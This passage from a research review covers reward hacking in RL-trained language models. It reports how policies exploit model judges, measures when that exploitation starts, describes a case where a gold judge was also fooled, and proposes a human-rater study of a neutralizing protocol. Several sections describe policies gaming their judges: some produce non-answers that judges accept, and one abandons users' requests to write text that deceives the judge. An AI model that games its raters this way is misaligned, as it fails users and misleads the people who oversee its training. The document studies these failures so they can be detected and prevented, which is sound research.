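At step 50, the runs with the correct reward also showed mostly sharpening, so sharpening is a feature of this training method and not a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. One of Wang's validity checks failed because the starting policies scored 2 to 3 points lower when re-measured, and Wang couldn't find out why. The gains above compare measurements made in the same way, which should limit the effect of this discrepancy.

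*Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that greedy accuracy counts only one of the answers a policy might give, so two policies with very different error rates under sampling can have identical greedy accuracy. If users receive sampled answers, sharpening helps them. A test of a rating protocol should report both greedy and sampled accuracy, and its FPR should come from answers sampled the way users would get them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses another version of this check, raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers are about as varied as the original model's and then comparing the two.

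### Onset in nats

The number of steps to onset depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Wang also recorded KL divergence. At h = 0.3, the divergence was 5.0 to 7.3 nats for the 0.5B policy and the Qwen 3B judge. For the 1.5B policy and the Qwen 7B judge, it was 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though Wang recorded it in only two of the four runs.

For large n, the best-of-n formula is close to log n − 1, so solving for n gives the number of samples that would reach the same KL divergence.

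| KL divergence at onset (nats) | Equivalent n in best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 400 |
| 7.3 | 4,000 |
| 13.5 | 2 million |
| 14.0 | 3.3 million |
| 15.8 | 20 million |

These are minimum values, because Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula can overstate the true divergence. The largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, reached only about 10 nats. That is enough to reach the KL divergence at onset for Qwen 3B but not for Qwen 7B. Both models then trained for at least another 100 steps, so practical best-of-n tests can't cover the KL range of even this small training experiment.

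Equal KL divergence still doesn't mean equal optimization pressure, and some of the divergence in Wang's runs presumably came from sharpening. A best-of-n test at 6 nats might be about as demanding as training at 14 nats, but we can't work out the conversion from Wang's data.

### Forecasting durability before training

Developers could avoid many training runs if measurements of the starting policy and judge predicted how durable the judge would be. Wang screened eight predictors on the first eight pairs and compared them with three simpler measures, including AUC and the starting FPR. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which is how steeply the probability that an answer is right rises with the judge's score. Its rank correlation with the judge's resistance to fooling, as measured by the plateau, was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

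Wang then fixed the prediction formula, recorded its fingerprint, and trained the smaller policy against three new judges, looking at the results only after the runs were complete. The slope ranked Llama 8B and OLMo 7B in the wrong order, and its average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, twice that of AUC. The slope mostly reflected how widely a judge's scores vary, which differs between model families. With eight candidate predictors and only eight pairs, one predictor could easily have correlated strongly by chance.

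AUC ranked all three new judges correctly, but random guessing would do that one time in six, so the test was inconclusive about AUC. It also showed that a correlation of 0.95 in the screening data did not guarantee a useful forecast. Preregistering the formula made the failure visible, because analyzing all 11 pairs together afterwards could have made a different predictor look best.

Lyu and colleagues had more success with the narrower question of which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of non-answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", that judges sometimes accept even when they have the correct answer. For each one, they multiplied the judge's false positive rate by how often the starting policy produced it. With 256 answers per training step, a non-answer that makes up 4% of the policy's output and passes 30% of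 the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times, so the policy should exploit it later despite its higher false positive rate.

In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, this product identified the weakness it exploited first, while FPR alone did so in 6. The product was also right in nine of ten further runs, for which predictions were recorded before training. However, the 1.5B policy almost never produced these non-answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had added them to its fine-tuning data. The method also requires a list of weaknesses to count, which would be hard to compile for the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's study. And it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a non-answer that the judge accepted more often, so the final FPR could be higher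 than the first exploit suggested.

Lyu and colleagues also found that policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so an accepted non-answer influences training more when the judge rejects most of the rest. Accepted non-answers had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. A durability test that uses only easy questions could therefore make a weak judge look safe.

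Onset can also vary between repeated runs of the same experiment. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems whose automated rewards had known loopholes. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start didn't always become dominated by exploits sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that predicts a range of onset times. After being fitted to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight new training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11% on average. Estimating the median from five actual runs of each new setup gave an error of 24%. The simulator reduces the number of training runs needed, but it still requires some that show how the exploits spread, so a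 static test can't replace them.

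## When the gold standard is itself fooled

Wang could measure how far each judge was fooled because every school mathematics problem has a known answer. Essays and advice have no such answers, so experimenters often use a strong language model as the gold judge, much as Gao and colleagues used a large reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in which the policy learned to fool the gold judge as well. All the raters were models.

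### A gold curve that kept rising

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before scoring. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

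Training against judges without reasoning produced the familiar overoptimization curve. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their training judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but no judge size or KL penalty prevented it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By these curves alone, the larger reasoning judges looked durable.

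A static test would not have predicted the difference. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement expected by chance and here has a maximum of 100. The 14B judge without reasoning, which had the falling gold curve, scored 87.8, slightly higher than the 85.9 scored by the 4B judge with reasoning.

### What the answers contained

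Liu and colleagues then read the answers. The Llama 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped carrying out users' requests and, consistently in more than 100 examples, wrote text that deceived the judge into giving it high scores. The judge's instructions already said to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and several rewrites of those instructions to target this pattern didn't help.

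The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and close to o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Arena-Hard did not expose these policies, even though its judge, prompts and rating format all differ from those used in training. The policies built on other base models scored lower on the benchmark.

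These scores include a correction for style, similar in purpose to those on public leaderboards. Without it, the creative-writing scores were 85.6% for the first policy and 99.2% for the second. The correction therefore raised the first deceptive policy's score and left the second's above 90%.

A person would presumably notice that the policy hadn't done what the user asked, so this exploit may not work on human raters. For the same reason, an experimenter can catch it just by reading a few dozen answers from late in training.

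### How a proxy can share the gold judge's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, the judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained on that reasoning (85.1 against 85.9), but policies trained against it showed ordinary overoptimization. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Another explanation is that a judge trained to copy this reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the copy also works on the original. But this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had supplied none of the training data.

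By ordinary standards, gpt-oss-120b is a good judge. It was the stronger judge in the checklist experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where it agreed with the panel on about 92% of items.

A rising gold curve is evidence of durability only if the gold label doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 afterwards, and 400 are wrong each time. Raters approve 160 of the wrong answers before training and 240 afterwards, so the true FPR rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The gold judge errs only on wrong answers that the raters approve, accepting 16 of them before training and 144 afterwards.

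| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| True FPR | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Answers the gold judge calls wrong | 384 | 256 |
| Of these, answers the raters approve | 144 | 96 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Measured FPR | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The experimenter would report that accuracy had risen by 13 points and that the protocol had resisted persuasion completely. Neither would be true.

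### Where gold labels come from

| Gold label | Independence from the raters' weaknesses | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | High, because wording can't sway it | Very low once the answers are known | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, right answers in an unexpected form |
| Full test suite | High if the policy never trains on the tests | High to write, low to run | Faults that no test covers |
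| Untimed experts | Partial, because they read the same prose | Highest | Errors outside their knowledge or hidden by presentation |
| Stronger model | Lowest, especially if the proxy learned from it | Low | Errors that models have in common |

Exact matching, as in Zhou's audit, is the best choice where possible, but it restricts a study to questions with short answers. For other tasks, experimenters have to rely on labels from models or people, and can try to make those labels more independent.

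### Several models in place of one

A common precaution is to use several gold judges from different developers, but shared errors limit how much they add, as they do for panels that supply the reward. Afrin and Shihab's variance formula implies that k judges are worth only k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, making them worth 2.2. Human raters on the same data were worth 5.8 by the same measure.

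Kohli's nine model judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they matched that label 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it in almost every such case. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable minority readings. Even so, unanimous agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

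A stronger gold judge makes fewer mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to make the same ones. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlation among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

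The question put to the gold judge also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a strong checklist judge, strong models using the checklist preferred the trained policy, but those asked about overall quality without it preferred the starting policy, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less concise and less factually correct. So if a neutralizing protocol uses a checklist, the gold label shouldn't come from the same checklist.

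An experimenter can test before training whether a gold judge penalizes faults that the proxy doesn't. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two gold reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, and compared answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion with answers that didn't. The proxies scored both about equally, while the gold models scored the wrong answers 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The gold models therefore didn't share the proxies' weakness, at least on this fault.

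Ordinary prompts can still fail to reveal damage. In the same study, the gold score on ordinary prompts levelled off during training and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. But Wang, Du and colleagues also asked the policies 300 factual questions with known answers. One small Llama policy answered 35% correctly before reinforcement learning and 2% afterwards. It left the other 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. A model judge labelled these answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error. A small set of questions with known answers is therefore worth adding to any test that otherwise relies on model labels.

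### What experts add, and where they fail

The evidence on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* comes from crowd workers, whom Hosking and colleagues told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully labelled 300 of the answers themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

| Tone the model was asked for | Answers with factual errors, by crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, by the researchers |
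|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. Complex language didn't significantly change how often crowd workers reported factual errors, but it seemed to hide repetition, which they reported in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers reported in 15.2%.

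These figures show how badly quick checks can miss errors in confident prose, but they don't show whether experts are immune. The researchers knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) provides direct evidence that presentation sways experts. Its participants, who were themselves researchers, rated the quality of reviews of scientific papers, giving an average of 4.29 to reviews with useless padding and 3.73 to the shorter originals. The effect was similar for reviewers and for the meta-reviewers who assess their work. Rating a review's quality is more subjective than checking a fact, so an expert verifying one claim may be less easily swayed.

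Experts also disagree with one another. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) asked specialists which of two long answers they preferred. Agreement was moderate in technology, history and law, fair in biology and economics, and only slight in physics and chemistry. Narrower questions probably produce more agreement. In *ExpertQA* (2023), the researchers took two fields they knew well and rechecked experts' labels on individual claims. For most types of label, they agreed with more than 85% of the originals, though they appear to have seen those labels while rechecking, which may have raised the figure. It is therefore realistic to assume that a few percent of expert labels are wrong.

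### When correct answers carry the wrong label

Even an error rate of a few percent can distort the false positive rate, because correct answers labelled wrong end up among the wrong ones, and raters approve most of them. Let a be the true accuracy, e the share of correct answers that the gold label calls wrong, T the share of correct answers that raters approve, and F the true FPR. If every wrong answer has the right label, then

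measured FPR = (a·e·T + (1 − a)·F) / (a·e + 1 − a).

Suppose 5% of correct answers are labelled wrong, raters approve 90% of correct answers, and the true FPR is 0.40 throughout. These are the results for 4,000 answers at two levels of accuracy.

| | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 320 | 80 |
| Correct answers labelled wrong | 160 | 190 |
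| Of these, approved | 144 | 171 |
| Measured FPR | 464/960 = 0.48 | 251/390 = 0.64 |

The measured FPR rises by 16 points, although raters are no easier to persuade. Higher accuracy leaves fewer real errors, so the mislabelled answers make up nearly half of the "wrong" group instead of a sixth. This looks like a rise in residual persuasion, and it would count most heavily against a neutralizing protocol that made its policy more accurate. A control policy trained on correctness would show the same false rise.

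Wen and colleagues' human results are fairly safe from this problem because accuracy barely changed in their experiments. But mislabelled answers inflated the figures for Wang's strongest judge.

### Reducing and correcting label errors

A second expert can label each answer without seeing the first expert's verdict, the rater's verdict or which policy wrote the answer. Hiding the earlier verdicts matters even when the second expert is very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

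The two experts will sometimes disagree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes having a senior expert settle individual disagreements and a larger group take over when experts keep disagreeing about the same standard. These repeated disagreements also show where the labelling instructions need work.

Experts can also write a reference solution before they read any of the policy's answers, for the same reason that commit-first judging helps models. *Checking the Checkers* provides some indirect support for this, citing a study where policies scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark when trained with checklists written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the checklists were written without them. A reference solution can still be wrong or incomplete, and experts need to accept good answers that use a different approach.

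Rechecking every label is expensive, so an experimenter may want to relabel only the answers that were labelled wrong but that raters approved, since most of the distortion arises there. In the example, relabelling these answers perfectly changes the measured FPR from 0.48 to 0.39 at accuracy 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.37 at accuracy 0.95. Both figures are slightly below the true 0.40 because correct answers that the raters rejected are still labelled wrong. The same problem arises in evaluating medical tests. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the field's methods, says that rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. Also relabelling a random sample of the answers that were labelled wrong and rejected, and scaling up the result, removes this bias. Finding persuasive errors that the gold label missed requires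 relabelling a sample of the answers labelled correct as well.

If relabelling isn't possible, the formula can be solved for F over a range of assumed error rates. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, used a similar method to see how errors in its reference diagnoses might affect its results. For the two FPRs measured above, with T known to be 0.90, the formula gives the following values of F.

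| Assumed share of correct answers labelled wrong | Corrected FPR, first policy | Corrected FPR, second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7% | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The assumed rate only mildly affects the result for the less accurate policy, but for the more accurate one, raising it from 3% to 7% changes the conclusion from serious persuasion to almost none. A rate of 8% is impossible for that policy because the raters would have to have approved more "wrong" answers than they did. Relabelling its 390 "wrong" answers would resolve far more of this uncertainty than the correction can.

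## A combined design for testing a neutralizing protocol with human raters

None of the experiments described so far measured how often people approve wrong answers under a neutralizing protocol while a policy trains against that protocol. Together, though, they contain most of the parts needed for such a test.

| Experiment | Raters | Source of pressure | Gold label | Controls | What it cannot show |
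|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization curves (Gao and colleagues) | Reward models | Best-of-n, PPO | A larger reward model | Proxy size, policy size, amount of data | How far the gold model departs from what people want |
| Approval before and after training (Wen and colleagues) | 45 people | PPO, measured at two points | Untimed readers' answers, full test suites | Blinded raters, questions both policies got wrong, a policy trained on correctness | The FPR between those two points, or under a neutralizing protocol |
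| Debate and consultancy (Khan and colleagues) | Models, 21 people | Best-of-n, revision after critiques | Known answers | Equal transcript length, verified quotations | How human accuracy changes as persuaders get stronger |
| Rewards with an added bias (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | Models | Reinforcement learning | The same judge without the bias | A policy trained without the bias | Whether people share the bias |
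| Commit-first judging (Zhou) | Models | DPO, best-of-n | Exact match, unit tests | Correctness as the reward, an untrained judge | Whether it works for essays or advice |
| Judges of different strength (Wang) | Models | GRPO | Exact match | Several judges for each policy, correctness as the reward | Whether people resist as these judges do |
| A fooled gold judge (Liu and colleagues) | Models | GRPO | A strong model judge | Judges with and without reasoning | True quality once the gold judge is fooled |

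The design below combines these parts. It is a proposal, and no study in the table has tried it.

### Training and rating the policies

The task needs known answers and explanations long enough to persuade someone. Reading questions like those in QuALITY meet both conditions. The starting policy should get roughly half of them right, because a very accurate policy leaves too few wrong answers to rate. The experimenter then takes seven steps:

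1. Collect raw and neutralized ratings on the same answers. One group of people rates the starting policy's answers as written, and another group rates neutralized versions of them. Both groups give a level of confidence instead of a bare yes or no.
2. Train one reward model on each set of ratings. Both have the same size and the same number of labels, and the model trained on neutralized feedback always scores neutralized text.
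3. Use each reward model to select from the same pool of answers by best-of-n, with n = 4, 16 and 64.
4. Train a policy against each reward model by reinforcement learning, and save at least three checkpoints at matching KL divergences.
5. Train another policy in the same way, but with correctness as the reward.
6. Have new raters judge right and wrong answers from every policy, including the starting policy, under both protocols.
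7. Have experts label the correctness of those answers without a time limit, and compare their labels with the known answers.

Everyone who supplies ratings in step 1 should pass the same qualifying test before the experimenter assigns them to a protocol. Otherwise, one protocol might end up with better raters. Khan and colleagues cut their pool from 30 people to 21 based on how well the raters agreed with each other and how good their explanations were. They deliberately didn't select for correct answers, so the gold labels didn't influence who did the judging.

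Step 6 needs new raters because the policy may have learned the specific mistakes of the people whose ratings trained it. Each new rater uses only one protocol, since reading plain rewrites could change how someone reacts to a polished original. Raters see each question once and get no feedback on their verdicts, which keeps them from improving during the test.

They also need to be blind to the policy, the amount of training and the reward model's score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of language models, withheld the equivalent information from the people who checked its model judge. They didn't know which model a submission came from, which experimental condition it belonged to, or what score the model judge had given it.

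The gold-reward arm matters for training but not for best-of-n. Selection by correctness returns a wrong answer only if all n are wrong, and then it has no basis for choosing among them. The wrong answers it returns are therefore no more persuasive, on average, than the starting policy's wrong answers to the same questions.

Before collecting any ratings, the experimenter should write down which checkpoint will be used for the main result. With three values of n, three checkpoints and two protocols, at least one comparison could easily look striking by chance.

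### The estimate

For each protocol, the main quantity is the rise in FPR that training on its ratings causes, less the rise in the gold-reward arm:

excess rise = (FPR after training − FPR at the start) − (FPR of the gold-reward policy − FPR at the start).

Raters judge all three policies under the same protocol and on matched wrong answers. These invented figures show the calculation.

| Policy | FPR under raw rating | FPR under neutralized rating |
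|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gold-reward policy | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Policy trained on that protocol's ratings | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Excess rise | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Neutralizing has halved the excess rise, from 20 points to 10. The starting policy's FPR cancels out of the formula, so the excess rise is the trained policy's FPR minus the gold-reward policy's. Raters still need to judge the starting policy's outputs so that the study can report the plain rise alongside the excess rise. Comparing the two would show whether worse prose in the gold-reward arm, as on Wen and colleagues' reading task, had inflated the excess rise.

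Matched wrong answers are answers to questions that every policy in the comparison got wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much worse at recognizing its own wrongly accepted answers than those of a small policy (AUC of 0.617 against 0.894). But the two sets contained different items, so the paper does not treat the gap as evidence that models are worse at judging themselves. If raw and neutralized arms were compared without matching, a difference between them could also come from the items.

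### Does the neutralizer keep the claims?

If the neutralizer, the model or editor that rewrites answers, changes what an answer claims, raters are no longer judging the policy.

An automatic similarity score is the easiest check to run. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to compare personal stories with language models' rewrites of them. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The paper interprets this as confirmation that the rewriting mainly changed form. A score like this would catch a rewrite that changed the subject, but it might barely change if the neutralizer dropped a "not" or altered a date.

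People therefore have to compare the two versions. *AuthorMix* (2026) had three raters per item decide whether a rewrite fully preserved, partially preserved or substantially changed the original's meaning. In a test of persuasion, raters would do better to judge each claim separately, because a rewrite can keep nine claims intact and alter the one that makes the answer wrong.

The design also needs a separate check of whether neutralizing changes how certain an answer sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when rewriting, 129 people compared human-written scientific findings with model versions that made the same claims. They saw each pair in random order and chose the text that communicated the claim more confidently. An experimenter could run the same comparison on original and neutralized answers. Neutralizing is meant to remove some confidence,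 but a neutralizer that makes hesitant wrong answers sound more certain also makes them more persuasive.

Fully automatic separation of content from style can go badly wrong. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to split headlines into a content part and a style part. The style part mostly captured a sentence's grammatical structure, and the rewritten headlines included "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." Fein and colleagues concluded that reward models' preference for the style of particular language models is so entangled with content that they don't expect a simple global correction to work.

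### Does it repair or add errors?

A language model told to tidy up an answer may also correct the answer's arithmetic. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and the neutralizer repairs 5% of the starting policy's wrong answers. If the experimenter still counts the repaired answers as wrong, the measured FPR is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.425. If the trained policy makes smaller errors that are easier to repair, and the share repaired rises to 15%, the measured FPR becomes 0.475. The experimenter could mistake this 5-point increase for residual persuasion, even though the raters' approval rates for wrong and right answers haven't changed.

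The experts should label each answer twice, once as the policy wrote it and once after neutralizing, without knowing that the two versions are related. The first label measures the policy's accuracy, and the second should be used to compute the FPR under neutralized rating. The labels should be compared answer by answer, because errors that neutralizing repairs and errors it adds can cancel out in the totals. Answers whose label changes should be left out of the matched set so that both protocols rate the same mistakes.

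### Holding style fixed while swapping content

Ordinary answers can't show how well a neutralizer separates presentation from content, because a policy's right and wrong answers usually differ in both. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change only the content. The paper studies language bias in model judges, and uses this method to measure how improbable an answer is under a judge model without also measuring how improbable its phrasing is.

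A model first answers a question in its own words, without seeing the answer options. GPT-4.1 then writes two new responses in that style, one with the correct option and the other with an incorrect option, and marks the part of each that contains the answer. The two responses must be identical outside the marked part. The prompt also instructs GPT-4.1 to check its first attempt for problems, such as wording outside the marked part that reveals which answer follows.

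This check can fail, as the paper's own example shows. The question asked what makes an action intrinsically permissible, and the model's natural answer ended with "regardless of its consequences". Both new versions keep that phrase, so in the incorrect one the action is permissible only because of its effects, regardless of its consequences. A careful rater could spot that contradiction without knowing any philosophy. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they had too many outputs to check by hand. An experimenter using a few hundred pairs could check them all by hand and should do so.

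To test a neutralizer, the experimenter takes one style from the starting policy and another from the policy trained on raw feedback, and puts the same right and wrong content into both. Separate groups of raters then judge the four versions, either as written or after neutralizing. With a good neutralizer, the results might look like this:

| Version | Approved as written | Approved after neutralizing |
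|---|---|---|
| Right answer, starting style | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right answer, trained style | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Wrong answer, starting style | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer, trained style | 0.60 | 0.41 |

In these constructed figures, the effect of style almost disappears, while raters still approve right answers 40 points more often than wrong ones. Both results matter because a neutralizer that reduced every answer to a vague summary would also remove the effect of style, but raters could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

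The table also shows why the experimenter needs all four versions. The trained style adds 10 points to right answers and 20 to wrong ones. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) treats an essay's score as the sum of a content part and a style part, so it assumes that a given style adds the same amount whatever the essay argues. The study had a language model rewrite American students' essays in several styles to find out why richer students got higher scores, and attributed 69% of the gap to content and 26% to style. Its assumption may be reasonable for school essays, but style could easily matter more for a weak argument, because it can hide the flaws. An average over right and wrong answers would then understate style's effect on the FPR. Human graders also never saw the rewrites, which were scored by models trained on the grades of the originals.

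Model judges have done poorly in tests of this type. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and grading criterion fixed but changed the response so that the correct verdict reversed. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, though some of the failures may come from ambiguous criteria or badly constructed responses. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested model judges of research ideas, and the hardest cases combined weakened substance with persuasive presentation. A tool that extracted the substance first generally helped judges recognize it, but its effect on their style bias varied by judge. A neutralizer could likewise pass one half of the four-version test and fail the other.

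Swapping content works best for short answers. If an answer is a long argument, changing its conclusion leaves reasoning that supports the original one, so the argument has to change too. The test also doesn't cover persuasion through content, such as the selective quotations in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

### Can raters guess the source?

If raters can tell which policy wrote a neutralized answer, some presentation has survived. *PersonaFactory* (2026) ran a similar check on a language model's rewrites of user prompts. Raters judged whether each text came from a person or a model, and they were right 55.3% of the time. That is close to chance, but with only 85 judgments, the 95% interval runs from 44.7% to 65.4%. If raters' true accuracy is 55%, an experimenter needs about 780 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than chance.

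Raters may guess correctly because the policies make different claims, even if no style has leaked. The swapped answers rule this out by showing raters the same content written in the two policies' styles and then neutralized, so only presentation can help them guess. Raters could also score how alike two neutralized answers are. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) provides a five-point scale on which raters give a high score if the same person in the same mood could have written both texts, even when the content differs.

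Small traces left in a rewritten text can reveal its source. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports that some of the rewriting methods it compared often left placeholders such as "Your Name" in the text, which could have tipped off the people judging it. The study therefore also reported its results without those items.

The experimenter should repeat all these checks on answers from the final checkpoints. The neutralizer is part of what the policy trains against, so the policy may learn to write confused arguments that the neutralizer turns into clear ones. Checking only the starting policy's answers would be a static test of the neutralizer.

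### How many wrong answers the test needs

Only wrong answers count towards the FPR, so they determine the size of the study. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of wrong answers in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p)] / d²,

where the sum runs over the conditions in the comparison, p is the FPR in each, and d is the difference to detect. For a rise from 0.40 to 0.50, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 384.

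Comparing the two protocols is harder. Suppose the gold-reward policy has an FPR of 0.40 under both protocols, while the other policy has an FPR of 0.60 under raw rating and 0.50 under neutralized rating. The difference to detect is again 10 points, but it now depends on four measured rates instead of two. The sum becomes 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.97, and each of the four cells needs about 760 wrong answers.

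These figures hold only if all judgments are independent. In practice, a lenient rater approves more answers of every kind, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than 20 from different people. If each rater judges m wrong answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

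| Within-rater correlation | Rise from 0.40 to 0.50, per condition | Halving a rise from 0.40 to 0.60, per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 384 | 760 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 910 |
| 0.05 | 750 | 1,480 |
| 0.10 | 1,120 | 2,210 |

The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it. The correction also assumes that each rater judges only one policy. If raters judge several policies under the same protocol, as in step 6, a lenient rater raises all the FPRs together, and subtracting one FPR from another cancels the leniency. If raters differed only in leniency, about 760 per cell would then be enough again. They probably also differ in how easily a trained policy persuades them, so 1,480 is the safer number to plan for.

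By this standard, existing human studies are small. Wen and colleagues had roughly a hundred matched wrong answers per policy, which gives 80% power to detect a rise of about 20 points. That was enough to detect the rises of 18 to 24 points they found. But a comparison of two protocols with a hundred answers per cell could reliably detect a difference between their rises only if it was at least about 28 points, so it would usually miss a protocol that halved the effect.

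Four cells of 1,480 require about 5,900 judgments of wrong answers. Raters should see about as many right answers, or they will learn to reject everything, so the total is nearly 12,000 judgments. At three minutes each, they would take about 600 hours. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours and Khan and colleagues' took more than a thousand, so the test is expensive but feasible. At the $1.50 to $3 per judgment that Wen and colleagues paid for reading questions, the ratings would cost between $18,000 and $36,000. That budget covers the main comparison at one checkpoint. The other checkpoints and cells can have smaller samples if the experimenter treats them as secondary.

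If each rater evaluates 20 wrong answers, the main comparison needs about 300 raters. The experiment has to recruit more than that, because some will drop out or fail attention checks. In the study of student texts, 24 of 32 participants finished, and the same rate here would mean recruiting about 400.

Finding enough questions may be harder than finding enough raters. If all the policies get the same 30% of questions wrong, collecting 1,480 matched wrong answers requires nearly 5,000 questions. Having several people judge each answer reduces the number of questions needed, but adds less information than new questions would. Khan and colleagues' 953 test judgments covered only 47 questions, so they are much better evidence of how people judge those questions than of how people judge reading questions in general.

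The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Rating thousands of answers from one policy gives a precise FPR for that policy, but another run with a different random seed might produce a policy with a different FPR. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's final approval rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points over three runs, while the Gemma policies fooled their judge in three runs out of five. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. Keeping 80% power to detect the 10-point difference would then take about eight runs per arm and twice as many ratings, spread evenly over the runs. (This assumes that differences between gold-reward runs largely cancel, since both protocols rate the same gold-reward policies.) A team that can do only one run per arm can still learn something, but it should describe the result as a comparison of two policies, not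 of two protocols.

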